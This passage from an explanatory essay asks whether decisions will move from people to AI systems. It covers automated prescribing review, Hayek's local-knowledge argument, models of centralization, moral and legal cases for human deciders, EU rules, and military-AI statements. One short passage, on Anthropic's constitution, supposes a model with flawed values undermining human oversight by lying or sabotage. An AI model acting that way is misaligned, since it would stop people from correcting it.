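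The same paper points out that combining independent human and machine judgments by formula is reliably more accurate than either alone. This avoids the reviewer's main difficulty, because she gives her opinion without seeing the machine's and the formula weighs the two. In the radiology experiment, a correct combination would have been more accurate than 86% of the radiologists, compared with 78% for the AI alone.

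This formula is awkward for human primacy because the radiologist's opinion counts but she no longer has the final say, and the most accurate partnership may be one in which she never does. She might also exaggerate her estimates to pull the result her way. She and her colleagues could still decide what the formula is for and when to stop using it, so they would keep control of the aim while giving up the individual decisions.

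Measurement also works only where people agree on what counts as success. A court can compare its judges with an algorithm by counting missed appearances, but it can't score a judge's mercy toward a 19-year-old this way, because people disagree about whether the mercy was right.

### Reviewing less as the record grows

A pilot in Utah reduces human review step by step. Becker's Hospital Review reported in October 2026 that the state is letting an AI from Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments.

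| Patients | What the physician does |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription before it is issued |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews the decisions afterward |
| After that | Checks a weekly sample |

The number of prescriptions reviewed limits what the state can learn at each stage. If the physician finds no serious mistake in the first 100, the true rate could still be about 3%, because a system with that rate would make no serious mistakes in 100 cases about 5% of the time. By the same reasoning, the rate could still be 0.6% after 500 cases without a serious mistake. Both figures hold only if the physician notices every serious mistake, and she may find it harder to keep looking closely as the AI's run of good prescriptions gets longer.

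Checking weekly samples is a slow way to notice a change. Suppose the AI starts making a serious mistake in one prescription out of 200, and the physician checks 20 a week. She will find one every ten weeks on average, and by then many other patients will have had the wrong treatment. That may be acceptable for acne creams, since a patient can usually stop using one that doesn't suit her, but it would be much harder to accept for jail sentences.

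Unlike Robodebt, Utah's plan at least uses the physician's early checks to judge whether the system is fit to work alone, as well as to review each patient's prescription. But reviewing a sample of prescriptions keeps people in control only if the state would respond to bad results by again requiring a physician to approve every one. That might be easy in a pilot with a few hundred patients, but if the AI were treating most of the state's acne, someone would have to find enough physicians to review all the prescriptions.

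## Local knowledge: whether AI moves decisions to the center

The few bail judges who beat the algorithm seem to have done so by making good use of facts it lacked. Friedrich Hayek argued for leaving economic decisions to the people on the spot because they have much the same kind of local knowledge. If AI can collect that knowledge, shop managers and loan officers may lose decisions to headquarters.

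### The socialist calculation debate

The argument comes from a dispute about whether a government could plan a whole economy. In 1920 the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises argued that a government that owned all the factories and machines could not plan sensibly, because nobody would buy or sell them and so they would have no real market prices. A planner choosing between a steel bridge and a concrete one would have no way to tell which material other users needed more.

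Oskar Lange, a Polish economist, replied in the 1930s that planners could find the right prices by trial and error. They could start with any prices, then raise the price of goods that ran short and lower the price of goods that piled up.

Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that planners would lack the knowledge they needed. He accepted that a panel of experts might collect scientific knowledge, but doubted that it could collect "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place". A shipper may know which steamers are about to sail half empty, and a merchant may know of spare stock that could replace a failed delivery. Statisticians lose such details because they must group things that differ in location or quality, and the details quickly go out of date. Hayek therefore wanted to leave decisions to the "man on the spot".

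That man also needs to know how his decision fits into the rest of the economy, but he can learn most of this from prices. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises and he uses less of it. He doesn't need to know whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for tin.

Hayek argued that nobody can gather all the local knowledge in one place, and that no single mind could process it if somebody did. Lange took up the second problem in his 1967 essay "The Computer and the Market". He wrote that his answer to Hayek would now be "so what's the trouble?", because a computer could solve the planners' equations in less than a second. He thought the market looked like a computing device from before electronics.

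Lange still wanted to keep markets. Some problems would be too large or too costly for any computer, and socialist countries already sold consumer goods through markets. He thought computers would be most useful for long-term investment, because today's prices reflect today's conditions and a large investment changes those conditions.

His computer did not answer the other half of Hayek's case, because somebody still has to supply the numbers in the equations. Solving the equations instantly doesn't help if they leave out the half-empty steamer. The Soviet Union never fully tested the idea. According to Cosmos Institute's *AI won’t fix central planning*, Victor Glushkov proposed a nationwide computer network to the Soviet authorities in 1962, but they balked at a price equal to more than a trillion of today's dollars.

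### The forecast for the 1980s

In "Management in the 1980's" (1958), Harold Leavitt and Thomas Whisler expected middle management to shrink and top managers to take back decisions they had delegated. Pinsonneault and Kraemer (1993), in *The Impact of Information Technology on Middle Managers*, explain that such forecasts rested on the view that middle managers mostly carried information up and orders down, and that computers could do both. Most of the remaining managers would move down into routine work and a few would rise to the top, leaving the company shaped like an hourglass.

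Leavitt himself soon had to report that this wasn't happening yet. In *Tasks, Organization Structures, and Computer Programs*, written in the 1960s, he and Klahr found that middle managers "have not been swept away". Companies were gathering more information at the center, but it was less clear that they were moving decisions there. Sometimes people at every level used the central information and made as many decisions as before, or more. Leavitt could fairly object that 1966 was too early to judge. But in *From Middle Management to Knowledge Organization*, the management writer Peter Drucker later looked back on a twenty-year boom in middle management and wrote that few predictions had "been disproven so fast and so completely".

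The evidence was more mixed than Drucker suggested. Pinsonneault and Kraemer reviewed sixteen studies. Seven found or implied that computers reduced the number of middle managers, while nine suggested an increase. In 19 insurance companies, for example, computers led to fewer levels of management and more centralized decisions. At a shoe manufacturer, clerical staff fell by 17% while managerial staff grew by more than 22%.

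Pinsonneault and Kraemer thought the result depended on who controlled the computers. Top managers could use them to replace middle managers, while middle managers with control could hand over their routine work and expand the rest of their jobs. One of the sixteen studies, which covered 110 manufacturers in New Jersey, found that companies with computers in their plants tended to decentralize decisions, while those with computers at head office tended to centralize them. *Middle Management Downsizing*, a later survey of 155 city governments, likewise found that computers were associated with fewer middle managers where authority was centralized and more where it was decentralized.

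Bloom, Garicano and colleagues (2010) gave a different explanation in *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization*. They argued that two kinds of technology have opposite effects on where decisions are made. Suppose a plant manager can either learn to make one kind of decision herself, at a cost of €1,000 a year, or ask headquarters each time, at €50 a call. Learning pays if the decision comes up more than 20 times a year. If software halves the cost of learning, it pays above 10 times a year, so she makes more decisions herself. If a better network instead cuts the cost of a call to €10, learning pays only above 100 times a year, so more decisions go to headquarters.

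Their data from manufacturers in the United States and seven European countries fit this pattern. Plant managers had more autonomy where they had software that gave them easy access to the company's information, and less where the company had a data network. Production workers had more autonomy where they had computer-aided design and manufacturing tools.

A plant manager can ask a language model how to judge an investment, and headquarters can have it read every report from every plant. We therefore can't tell from this theory whether AI will move decisions to headquarters or to the plants.

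Counting managers doesn't settle whether AI moves decisions to the center either. *Collaborative Work Management Technologies and Managerial Intensity in U.S. Corporations* reports that firms that adopted tools for employees to coordinate their work in real time had 3.2% less management relative to their size. But their job advertisements also put 5–7% more emphasis on working in decentralized settings. The managers' decisions seem to have gone down to their staff rather than up to their bosses. In any case, middle managers are not disappearing. Gavett and Sawhney (2025), in *What's the Future of Middle Management?*, note that their share of the American workforce has risen, and in June 2026 Fortune described the removal of management layers with AI agents as "far from mainstream."

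### Headquarters and two cafés

In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) model when AI would shift decisions toward the center. One of their examples is a café chain with a headquarters and two local managers. The three parties first agree who will own the cafés. Each then puts in effort that no contract could specify, such as learning what people in a neighborhood like to eat. Finally, they divide what the business earns.

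Ownership matters because people work harder if they will share in the results. The model uses the Shapley value to divide the earnings among headquarters and the two managers. Each party's share is the average of what it adds when it joins the business, taken over the six possible orders in which the three could join one at a time. The two managers can't do business with each other without headquarters.

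Two numbers describe the cafés:

- $\lambda$, the gain from coordination, is how many times more a manager's effort produces when headquarters directs both cafés together instead of one.
- $\alpha$, local autonomy, is the share of her effort's value that a manager could get by running her own café alone. (It has nothing to do with the $\alpha$ in the hiring model, which measured how well two parties' interests match.)

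Suppose an extra hour of a manager's effort is worth €60 when headquarters works with her café only, and $\alpha$ is 0.2, so the hour would be worth €12 if she worked alone. In two of the six orders she arrives last, and her hour adds the same amount whoever owns the cafés. In one order she arrives second, just after headquarters, and her hour adds €60 if she owns her café, or €60 times $\lambda$ if headquarters owns both. In the other three orders she arrives before headquarters, and her hour adds €12 if she owns her café and nothing if she doesn't.

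Leaving out the part that is always the same, an hour of effort earns her €16 if she owns her café (a sixth of €60 plus half of €12). It earns her €10 times $\lambda$ if headquarters owns both. Central ownership therefore gives her the stronger reason to work when

$$\frac{\lambda}{6} > \frac{1}{6} + \frac{\alpha}{2}, \quad\text{or}\quad \lambda > 1 + 3\alpha$$

With $\alpha$ at 0.2, the threshold is 1.6. Headquarters always has at least as much reason to invest when it owns the cafés. Above the threshold, everyone else does too, so the business earns more under central ownership. This is Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's Proposition 1. Below the threshold, the business might still earn more under central ownership if headquarters' own effort matters enough.

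Proposition 2 adds Hayek's point. Suppose a café produces nothing without its manager's knowledge of the neighborhood, which she cannot pass on. If she and headquarters work without the other manager, the second café produces nothing, even if headquarters owns it. Her reward under central ownership therefore no longer includes the gain from coordination and falls to €10. The gain disappears from headquarters' reward too, so headquarters has the same incentive to invest whoever owns the cafés. Local ownership is then better, however large $\lambda$ is.

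| What an extra hour earns the manager | Headquarters owns both cafés | Managers own their cafés |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge can't be passed on | €10 | €16 |
| Knowledge can be passed on, $\lambda$ = 1.5 | €15 | €16 |
| Knowledge can be passed on, $\lambda$ = 2 | €20 | €16 |

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think AI is undoing the premise of Proposition 2. Software turns paper archives into searchable data. It can learn from recordings of experts at work, picking up tacit knowledge, which they use but can't readily put into words. It also finds patterns that nobody on site knew, such as signs of fraud in millions of payments. Once headquarters can own the knowledge along with the café, Proposition 1 applies again, and central ownership is better if coordination is valuable enough.

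They deal with the limits of a single mind in a third proposition. If there are $N$ cafés and headquarters can keep track of only $K$ of them, central ownership is sure to win when

$$\lambda > \frac{N}{K}\left(1 + \frac{N+1}{N-1}\,\alpha\right)$$

For 100 cafés with $\alpha = 0.2$, the threshold is about 2.4 if headquarters can follow 50 of them and 1.2 if it can follow all 100. A language model that can read hundreds of pages at once raises $K$, which weakens this half of Hayek's case too.

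The model deals better with existing knowledge than with how that knowledge is kept up to date. Someone or something has to notice when tastes change. In the model, the café managers still do this after giving up their cafés, because they still share in the earnings. A real chain might pay them a flat wage to follow instructions, which would leave them little reason to learn anything the software didn't already know.

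### What has happened so far

Retailers began moving decisions to headquarters well before modern AI. In the 1980s Mrs. Fields Cookies ran its shops with software that determined when each shop mixed dough, which cookies it baked and when it handed out free samples. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig quote its co-founder, Debbi Fields: "The manager's responsibility is to execute the plan – not to plan". Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and headquarters staff decided which items each store would stock.

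American retailing has also become more concentrated. The four largest firms' share rose from less than 15% in the 1970s to more than 40%. Retailers with fewer than 100 employees took more than half of retail spending in 1982 and about a quarter in 2017. Across the private sector, firms that invest more in information technology have tended to grow larger.

These trends are consistent with the model, but they are weak evidence for it, because a large company can still let its shop managers decide a great deal, and companies also grow by buying their rivals. The Kenan Institute describes a study by Eva Labro, Mark Lang and Jim Omartian that offers more direct evidence about who decides inside a company, using census data on more than 25,000 American manufacturing plants. Plants that made more use of predictive analytics delegated fewer decisions to local managers and spent less on managers'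 pay, and headquarters had more control over what data the plants gathered. This is an association, and the software may not have caused it, since headquarters that already wanted more control may have been keener to buy the software.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also list forces that could keep decisions local. People may continue to notice things that machines miss, such as a customer's expression, and to handle rare cases for which there is little data. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect these advantages to shrink as AI improves. Laws may require a human decider, and people may simply prefer one. Local decisions may also work better in turbulent times, when reacting quickly matters.

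Distance is a more lasting reason to decide locally. A rover on Mars has to steer itself because a signal from Earth takes minutes to arrive, and trading programs run on computers close to the exchange because milliseconds matter. But a machine makes the local decision in both cases, so the need for speed can justify deciding locally without requiring that a person decide.

### Knowledge can flow the other way

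The model assumes that local managers hold the valuable unspoken knowledge. In his comment on the model, *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, Goldfarb points out that headquarters has such knowledge too. A franchise's head office knows about marketing and supply chains, while the franchisee often works from a manual. If AI made head office's knowledge available to everyone, a café owner could forecast demand and manage her stock as well as a large chain does, and might not need the chain.

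In the model's terms, her $\alpha$ would rise. If she could get 80% of the value of her effort working on her own, instead of 20%, the threshold for central ownership would go up from 1.6 to 3.4. Goldfarb cites an experiment in which individuals with AI matched teams without it. He also sees no reason why only large organizations should have the technology, since 40% of American adults under 65 had already used generative AI by late 2024.

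Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that knowledge can flow outward, but they still expect centralization where coordination matters a lot. Goldfarb answers that coordination doesn't require a single owner. Millions of small sellers use Shopify or Amazon's marketplace for payments and delivery while deciding for themselves what to sell. This is a good answer for decisions about products and prices, but less so for decisions about the marketplace itself, because the company that runs it can change the fees and search results, and a seller with no other way to reach her customers has to accept the changes.

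Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, also worries about who runs the center. In a 2023 essay for Project Syndicate, he called "AI socialism", the hope that AI could make central planning work, only a superficial challenge to Hayek. Even if a planner's computer could do everything a market does, he argues, the planner might use it badly. His example is the famine that killed five million Ukrainians in the early 1930s. He argues that Stalin had enough information and used it to take as much grain as possible.

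Acemoglu thinks AI companies pose a deeper challenge. Hayek's followers have used his argument to oppose regulation, assuming that markets left alone will keep knowledge dispersed. But a few large companies lead the development of AI, and much of humanity could end up getting its information from the same model. Acemoglu wants to keep decisions decentralized, as Hayek did, but thinks this may now require regulation.

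### Knowledge that nobody has yet

A more basic objection from Hayek's defenders is that much of the knowledge a planner would need doesn't exist until somebody tries something. The Cosmos Institute gives the example of the Sony Walkman. Sony's market research found no demand for a tape player that couldn't record, but co-founder Akio Morita launched one anyway in 1979. People came to want a Walkman partly by seeing it, so better data about their existing tastes wouldn't have helped a planner much.

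Davidson (2024), in *The economic institutions of artificial intelligence*, uses a similar distinction to explain why planning inside companies shows little about planning whole economies. He argues that AI can process existing information but can't replace the knowledge people produce by trading in a particular place and time. Walmart's head office can plan because it sees the prices its suppliers and rivals charge. A planner who ran the whole economy would have no outside prices to consult, as Mises argued.

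This is a strong objection to planning a whole economy, and it would still apply even if the planner's machines were far cleverer than people. It is much weaker against centralization in the café model, where headquarters still buys flour in a market and competes with other chains. Headquarters can also create knowledge. It could try a new pastry in ten cafés, see whether it sells, and send the recipe to the other ninety.

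The objection doesn't show that people have to do the experimenting, either. The Cosmos Institute thinks they do, and imagines a bank manager who senses that something is wrong when a business owner asks for more time to repay a loan. She takes in his posture and the rhythm of his speech all at once, and she cares about getting the decision right because her reputation depends on it. But bail judges also watched defendants in court, and the evidence suggests that what they saw made their predictions worse on average. The manager's hunch may be real knowledge, but the bank could learn how far to trust such hunches only by comparing them with what borrowers later did.

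Hayek's argument is about how many separate minds make the decisions, and it applies in much the same way if some of those minds are software. An economy in which millions of software agents bought and sold on their own knowledge would be decentralized in his sense, even if people made very few of the decisions.

### Who sits at headquarters

The café model also doesn't require headquarters to be a machine. If a chain of 100 cafés takes back the choice of what to bake, the number of people making it may fall from 100 to a handful, but that handful can still set the aim and hand the choice back to the cafés. At Mrs. Fields, managers carried out a plan whose purpose the founders had decided. So this mechanism may concentrate decisions among fewer people without passing them to machines, which would leave most people with less say but preserve human primacy.

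The few people left in charge would have to keep control of the decisions they had taken over. Headquarters can follow 100 cafés only because its software processes the sales figures, and an executive who relies on that software is much like the loan manager who looks into one application in ten. She has taken formal authority from the café managers, but the software may have the real authority. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model can't show whether this happens, because it treats headquarters as a single decision-maker with clear goals.

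## Legitimacy: the moral and legal case for a human decider

Hardly anyone would think a café chain had wronged its customers by giving software real authority over what it bakes. Many people would object to giving software the same authority over who goes to jail, and some would object even if it made fewer mistakes than judges do. They believe that people ought to make certain decisions, whether or not they make them better. No study of accuracy can refute this belief, because it is a moral claim. But it can have practical effects, because a law that requires a human judge keeps one in court however cheap the software becomes.

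### What computers ought not to do

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, came to this view through ELIZA, a program he wrote in the mid-1960s. It imitated a psychotherapist, largely by turning what people typed into questions. People confided in it, and according to The New Republic's *Does It Hold Up?*, some of his colleagues predicted cheap automated therapy for everyone. This alarmed Weizenbaum, and in 1976 he published *Computer Power and Human Reason*. In *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum’s Computer Power and Human Reason*, the Stanford computer scientist Bruce Buchanan (1976) described it as a book about the immorality of applying computers to tasks that only humans ought to do.

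Weizenbaum made a cautious argument and a bolder one. The cautious one was that nobody knew how to make a computer wise, so "we ought not now to give computers tasks that demand wisdom". Because of the word "now", anyone who relies on this argument has to check from time to time whether computers still lack wisdom, and drop it if they don't.

The bolder argument separates deciding from choosing. *Computer Power and Human Reason*, a summary from the Social Science Research Council, explains that Weizenbaum thought of deciding as calculation, which people can ultimately program. Choosing comes from judgment, which takes in emotions and other things nobody can calculate. Judgment here has its everyday meaning, which is broader than the economists'. When John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, asked what a judge knows that we cannot tell a computer, Weizenbaum found the question obscene. He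 allowed that a computer might sometimes reach the correct verdict, but he thought it would always do so on grounds that no human being should accept.

Improving the machines doesn't answer Weizenbaum's argument, because he already grants that their verdicts may be correct. But the argument won't persuade anyone who cares mostly about correct verdicts unless he can say what is wrong with the grounds on which machines reach them. He also complained, in a passage quoted in *The Limits of Computation*, that computers had strengthened an older pressure on man toward "an ever more mechanistic image of himself". That may be true, but it is a reason to worry about computers in general and doesn't identify which decisions to keep from them.

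### Wanting a person to decide

Daniel Susskind, who wrote about the economic limits on automation, thinks people may also keep some tasks because they care how the work is done. He calls these preference limits. For example, people pay more for hand-brewed coffee and still watch human chess players.

The preference most relevant to decisions is the one for empathy. Susskind distinguishes understanding what somebody feels from feeling it too. Software is already good at the first, and some systems can tell a genuine smile from a polite one better than people can. He sees no progress on the second, and expects none unless somebody builds a machine that is in some sense conscious. A dying patient may want a doctor who is moved by her suffering as well as competent at managing it. Susskind suggests people might want the same of a leader who has to make a big decision for a company.

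He also thinks people overestimate this preference. Accountants used to say that clients needed the personal touch, but many clients later switched to tax software. They had wanted a correct return, and talking to an accountant had been the only way to get one.

Surveys suggest that people's preferences depend heavily on the decision. In a Pew Research Center survey published in September 2025, 74% of American adults thought AI should play at least a small role in forecasting the weather, and 70% said the same about searching for financial crimes. But 73% thought it should play no role in advising people about their faith. A role could mean anything from giving advice to having the final say, so the figures don't measure how many decisions people would hand over completely. They fit the economists' division fairly well, since the popular uses are mostly prediction.

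In nine studies published in 2018, the psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray found that participants disliked the idea of machines making moral decisions in driving, law, medicine and war, partly because they thought machines can't fully think or feel. The dislike remained even when the machine's decision turned out well, but it weakened if the machine only gave advice.

A person who dislikes a machine's decision even though it turned out well can still change her mind after ten years in which its decisions nearly always turn out better than a doctor's. Susskind expects changes of mind like this. He thinks few people would insist on a human doctor or judge no matter how good the alternative became, and that tastes could even reverse, with people valuing a piece of music because a machine wrote it. If he is right, people's preference for human deciders may only delay the transfer of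 decisions to machines.

### Reasons to insist on one

Susskind's moral limits don't depend on what people like. He lists several reasons some people give for believing that a human ought to make certain decisions, such as sentencing an offender or firing a weapon.

One argument for a human decider comes from Immanuel Kant's moral philosophy. It holds that people, as rational creatures, have a capacity for moral judgment that a machine could imitate but not possess. Someone who believes this can accept that software would pass the same sentence as a judge and give the same reasons, but still object that nobody would have weighed those reasons. The difficulty is that the defendant gets the same sentence and explanation either way, so she has to hold that he has lost something he might never notice.

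Another ground is responsibility, since only a person can answer for a decision. This alone requires little human involvement, because people can answer for decisions they never see. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that responsibility also requires control. Suppose an autonomous weapon decides on its own to bomb soldiers who are surrendering. Sparrow argued that blaming the programmer or the commander would be unfair if they neither chose the attack nor could have foreseen it, and that punishing the weapon would make no sense. No one could then be fairly held responsible for the war crime. The law could still make someone pay compensation, just as it makes companies pay for defective products even when they took every care. But most people think that prison should depend on what someone did or neglected to do.

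John Tasioulas, a philosopher at Oxford, offers solidarity as a third ground. When one person judges another, both have a rational nature and can exercise it. The judge knows what it is like to be tempted or afraid, and she could one day be a defendant herself. Solidarity explains better than the other arguments why people feel so differently about courts and cafés, because it applies only where one person judges another and has little bearing on decisions such as what a café should charge.

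Real judges don't extend this solidarity equally. Virginia's judges gave shorter sentences to young defendants, which looks like fellow feeling, but longer ones to Black defendants. Tasioulas could answer that those judges failed to live up to an ideal that is still worth having. But a defendant serving the extra months could fairly object that the ideal hasn't helped him.

### How far better outcomes can outweigh the process

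Susskind himself objects that most of these arguments weaken as machines improve. If the value of a human decider is one consideration among several, better outcomes from machines can outweigh it. Only an argument that gives outcomes no weight avoids this objection.

A simple formula shows when this is so. Suppose an official decides claims for disability benefits and gets a share $h$ of them wrong, while software would get a share $m$ wrong. Each mistake costs $L$, and having a person decide is worth $K$ per claim to the people concerned. The official should keep the job as long as

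$$K > (h-m)L$$

If the official is wrong 5% of the time, a mistake costs €10,000 and $K$ is €200, then software that is wrong 4% of the time should not replace her, because it would save only €100 per claim. It should replace her if its error rate falls below 3%, because it would then save more than €200 per claim.

If $K$ is €600, though, software should never replace the official, because even perfect software would save only €500 per claim, the average loss from her mistakes. Susskind writes that there must be some level of technical progress at which the better outcome wins. This is plausible in medicine, where a machine might one day cure diseases that no doctor can treat. But when the best possible outcome is simply a correct decision, the gain can't exceed $hL$, so a mixed argument can hold even if the machine is perfect.

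This gives less protection to the decisions people most want humans to make. If a mistake means months in jail instead of a lost benefit, $L$ might be €100,000, and perfect software would save €5,000 per case. To justify keeping a human, $K$ would have to rise about as fast as the stakes. Perhaps it does, since people care more about having a human judge than a human benefits clerk. Software may also bring gains that the formula leaves out, such as a decision in a minute instead of eight months.

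A pure argument from process amounts to an unlimited $K$, so it holds for any $m$. But with a million claims a year and the same error rate, its defender would accept 50,000 wrong decisions that perfect software would have avoided. Susskind expects that even purists will eventually have to ask whether they care about those outcomes after all.

### Who pays for a human decision

The opposing case starts from the fact that the formula adds up costs and benefits without regard to who gets them. The public may feel better about a justice system with human judges, but defendants are the ones who go to jail because of the judges' mistakes. The New York bail simulation suggested that a court could jail far fewer people without more missed appearances. If a court could achieve even half that reduction in practice but refused because it believed judges should decide, thousands of people would lose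 their freedom for a principle they may not share.

Tal Zarsky, a law professor, goes further, arguing that automated systems can protect minorities by limiting the discretion of biased officials. He suspects that some of the unease about automation comes from a privileged majority that could rely on human officials to search other people first. John Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), reports this argument without endorsing it, because programmers can build their own biases into the software, though he thinks they could reduce the problem if they looked for it. The bail researchers' success in reducing racial disparities supports Zarsky's argument, at least for software that people have checked.

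The case against human deciders depends on knowing that the machine is more accurate, and that its accuracy is measured against the right goal. It also rests on the assumption that society must choose between human and machine for everyone, when sometimes the person affected could choose. A patient who accepts a higher risk of error to get a human diagnosis bears most of that risk herself. Individual choice doesn't work for bail, because other people bear the consequences if a defendant commits a crime after his release, or for tax inspection, because a tax evader would choose whichever inspector was easier to fool.

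### Decisions that nobody can follow

Danaher's own worry applies to public decisions generally, including ones where nobody sits in judgment. He calls it the threat of algocracy. By algocracy he means a system in which algorithms organize the information behind decisions and so limit how people can take part in them. He is not describing machines that seize power. His argument has two premises:

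1. A legitimate procedure for public decisions must allow people to participate in it and understand it.
2. Growing reliance on algorithmic systems limits how far people can do either.
3. So this reliance threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

Danaher models his argument on one by the philosopher David Estlund about rule by experts. Estlund argued that even if some group knows best what a government should do, that doesn't entitle it to rule, because the rest of us need reasons we can grasp. Danaher thinks algorithms are likely to be worse than experts in this respect.

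Danaher's example is an Amazon warehouse. People used to shelve similar things together, so anyone could find a book. Amazon's software puts each item wherever there is space and records the location, which wastes less room but can leave a tea kettle next to a novel. Workers understand the system's purpose but can't find anything without it. Danaher fears that people will end up in the same position with their government. He thinks a taxpayer must not only know that an algorithm looks for likely tax evaders but also be able to examine and challenge the factors it uses, though not every line of code. By this standard, SCHUFA told the rejected loan applicant too little about her score.

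Susskind's test gives a mixed result here because Danaher deliberately counts both process and outcomes. He points out that counting only outcomes might justify cruelty to witnesses if it produced more accurate verdicts, while counting only process might justify a fair procedure with terrible results. His argument therefore weakens as algorithms improve, which he accepts. He lists their benefits, such as catching tax evaders when the revenue agency is short of staff, and concludes that blocking the algorithms would be morally undesirable. But he is pessimistic about every way of living with them that he considers. He thinks human review fails if the reviewers can't understand the system, and that if they can, ordinary citizens must simply trust a new elite of reviewers.

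The second premise is more doubtful than it looks, because people often can't follow human decisions either. A doctor asked to justify a diagnosis may fall back on intuition, and Susskind expects that machines could one day give reasons we find easier to grasp. Even the University of Oregon's point system for fellowships was easier to defend than its committee's hunches.

Danaher also considered giving every citizen a private AI assistant to explain what the other algorithms were doing. He objected that ordinary people couldn't build one and would have to depend on whoever did. Anyone can now ask a chatbot to explain a tax ruling without having to build one, but they still depend on the few companies that make the chatbots. Even a clear explanation doesn't help someone contest a decision unless it describes how the decision actually came about.

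*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* (2025) objects to the argument on different grounds. It argues that opacity makes a government illegitimate when it leads officials to violate duties they owe the public, not because opacity is wrong in itself. An algorithm doesn't seem to have such duties. The paper concludes only that opponents of rule by algorithm need better reasons, not that such rule is legitimate. Danaher can reply fairly easily wherever people still run the government, because the officials who bought the algorithm do have duties. Australia's government owed the victims of Robodebt an explanation, whether a clerk or a computer calculated their debts. The paper's objection would matter more if there were no officials left to complain to.

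### What the rules require

European law included a right to a human decider well before modern AI. A 1995 directive, which Danaher quotes, gave people the right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing of their data. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, keeps this right with three exceptions. A company may let software decide alone if a contract with the person requires it or if she explicitly consents, and a government may authorize it by law. In the first two cases, she can still demand human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision.

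The GDPR therefore lets people claim or give up the right to a human decider, which is close to letting those affected choose. It protects their ability to contest a decision more firmly than it protects their right to a human decider, which is closer to Danaher's view than to Weizenbaum's.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of systems the law calls high-risk, including many used in lending, hiring, policing and the courts, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for automation bias, ignore or reverse an output, and stop the system. For most uses of software that identifies people from a distance by their faces or other features, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. According to The National Law Review (July 2026), an amendment has postponed the high-risk duties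 to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

The stated purpose of Article 14 is to prevent or minimize risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Its case for human oversight is therefore mostly about outcomes, and that purpose would count against human overseers if they turned out to add to the risks. The Act comes closest to an argument from process in its preamble, which has no binding force of its own. The preamble allows AI to support judges but states that the final decision must remain a human activity, with no condition about the AI's accuracy.

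Governments have been much vaguer about weapons. In November 2026, after President Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Faisal (2026), in *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, quotes Bessent more fully as saying that humans should always be involved in military decisions by "SI", the Trump administration's term for advanced AI, and that it "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions".

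The two halves of that sentence don't quite match, since the ban on autonomy covers only major actions. "Involved" is also a weak word. Danaher borrows a distinction from the debate about drones that makes this clear:

| Arrangement | What the weapon does | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | Attacks only on command | Orders each attack |
| Human on the loop | Selects targets and attacks by itself | Watches and can override it |
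| Human out of the loop | Selects targets and attacks by itself | Nothing |

The first two arrangements both involve a person. In the second, she may have a few seconds to stop an attack that nobody ordered, which is the situation Wiener feared most.

Voice of America reported in November 2026 that the agreement Bessent described appeared in no written statement after the talks. Catherine Thorbecke reported in December that, by China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". That phrase covers AI in general, and it had already been the headline of Stan's (2026) report on the leaders' September summit, *‘Always under human control’*. Neither side has explained how the arrangement would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). An earlier agreement was narrower but firmer. In November 2024 the White House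 put in writing that President Biden and Xi had affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons (The Star, *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons*, 2024).

At least one developer has also written a rule of this kind for the machines themselves. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models, a document it uses in training. Under it, Claude should generally put safety first and ethics second when aims conflict. Safety here means not undermining appropriate human oversight during the current phase of AI development. Claude may still decline to do something it thinks is wrong, but it shouldn't use lies or sabotage to stop people from correcting it.

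Anthropic places oversight above ethics because, it says, current models may be mistaken or have flawed values. A model with flawed values could undermine oversight while sincerely believing that it was doing right, so people need to be able to correct models whose ethics they can't yet check. This argument doesn't depend on humans having a special right to decide. It is Weizenbaum's cautious argument with "the current phase" in place of "now", and it would no longer apply if people found a reliable way to check a model's values. Until then, it has an advantage over the formula for the benefits official, because nobody needs to know $m$ to apply it.

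### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania appeared to give a machine the kind of public authority that these rules are meant to limit. Prime Minister Edi Rama presented the AI system Diella as his minister for public procurement. Tirana Times (2025) reported his promise that tenders would be "100 percent free from corruption" because Diella would be immune to bribes, threats and favoritism. According to Akin Gump's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025), Diella's main task was to assess each company's bid independently and objectively.

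Rama's case for this was entirely about outcomes. If officials sell contracts to their friends, a bidder gains little from having a human read her offer. In the formula, $h$ was high and nobody placed much value on $K$. Still, the president's decree made a person, Rama, directly responsible for Diella.

A year later, Diella was still doing little that Rama would have to answer for. Koha's *Albania created “Diella” to fight corruption*, which summarizes a New York Times report, says that in practice Diella helps people apply for government services online. In August 2026, IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* still described evaluating tenders as a future task for Diella. In a government presentation, the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, Rama said that work on the new procurement system was only about to begin.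 He said Diella would oversee steps such as writing the specifications and evaluating the bids, but people would still make the decisions.

Koha also mentions a December analysis from the German Council on Foreign Relations, which found that the AI ministry had made tender decisions more efficient and impartial. That finding is hard to explain if Diella was not yet evaluating tenders. Albania's case shows that a minister's title can come with little real authority, but so far it provides no evidence on whether a machine would award contracts more fairly or whether losing bidders would accept its decisions.

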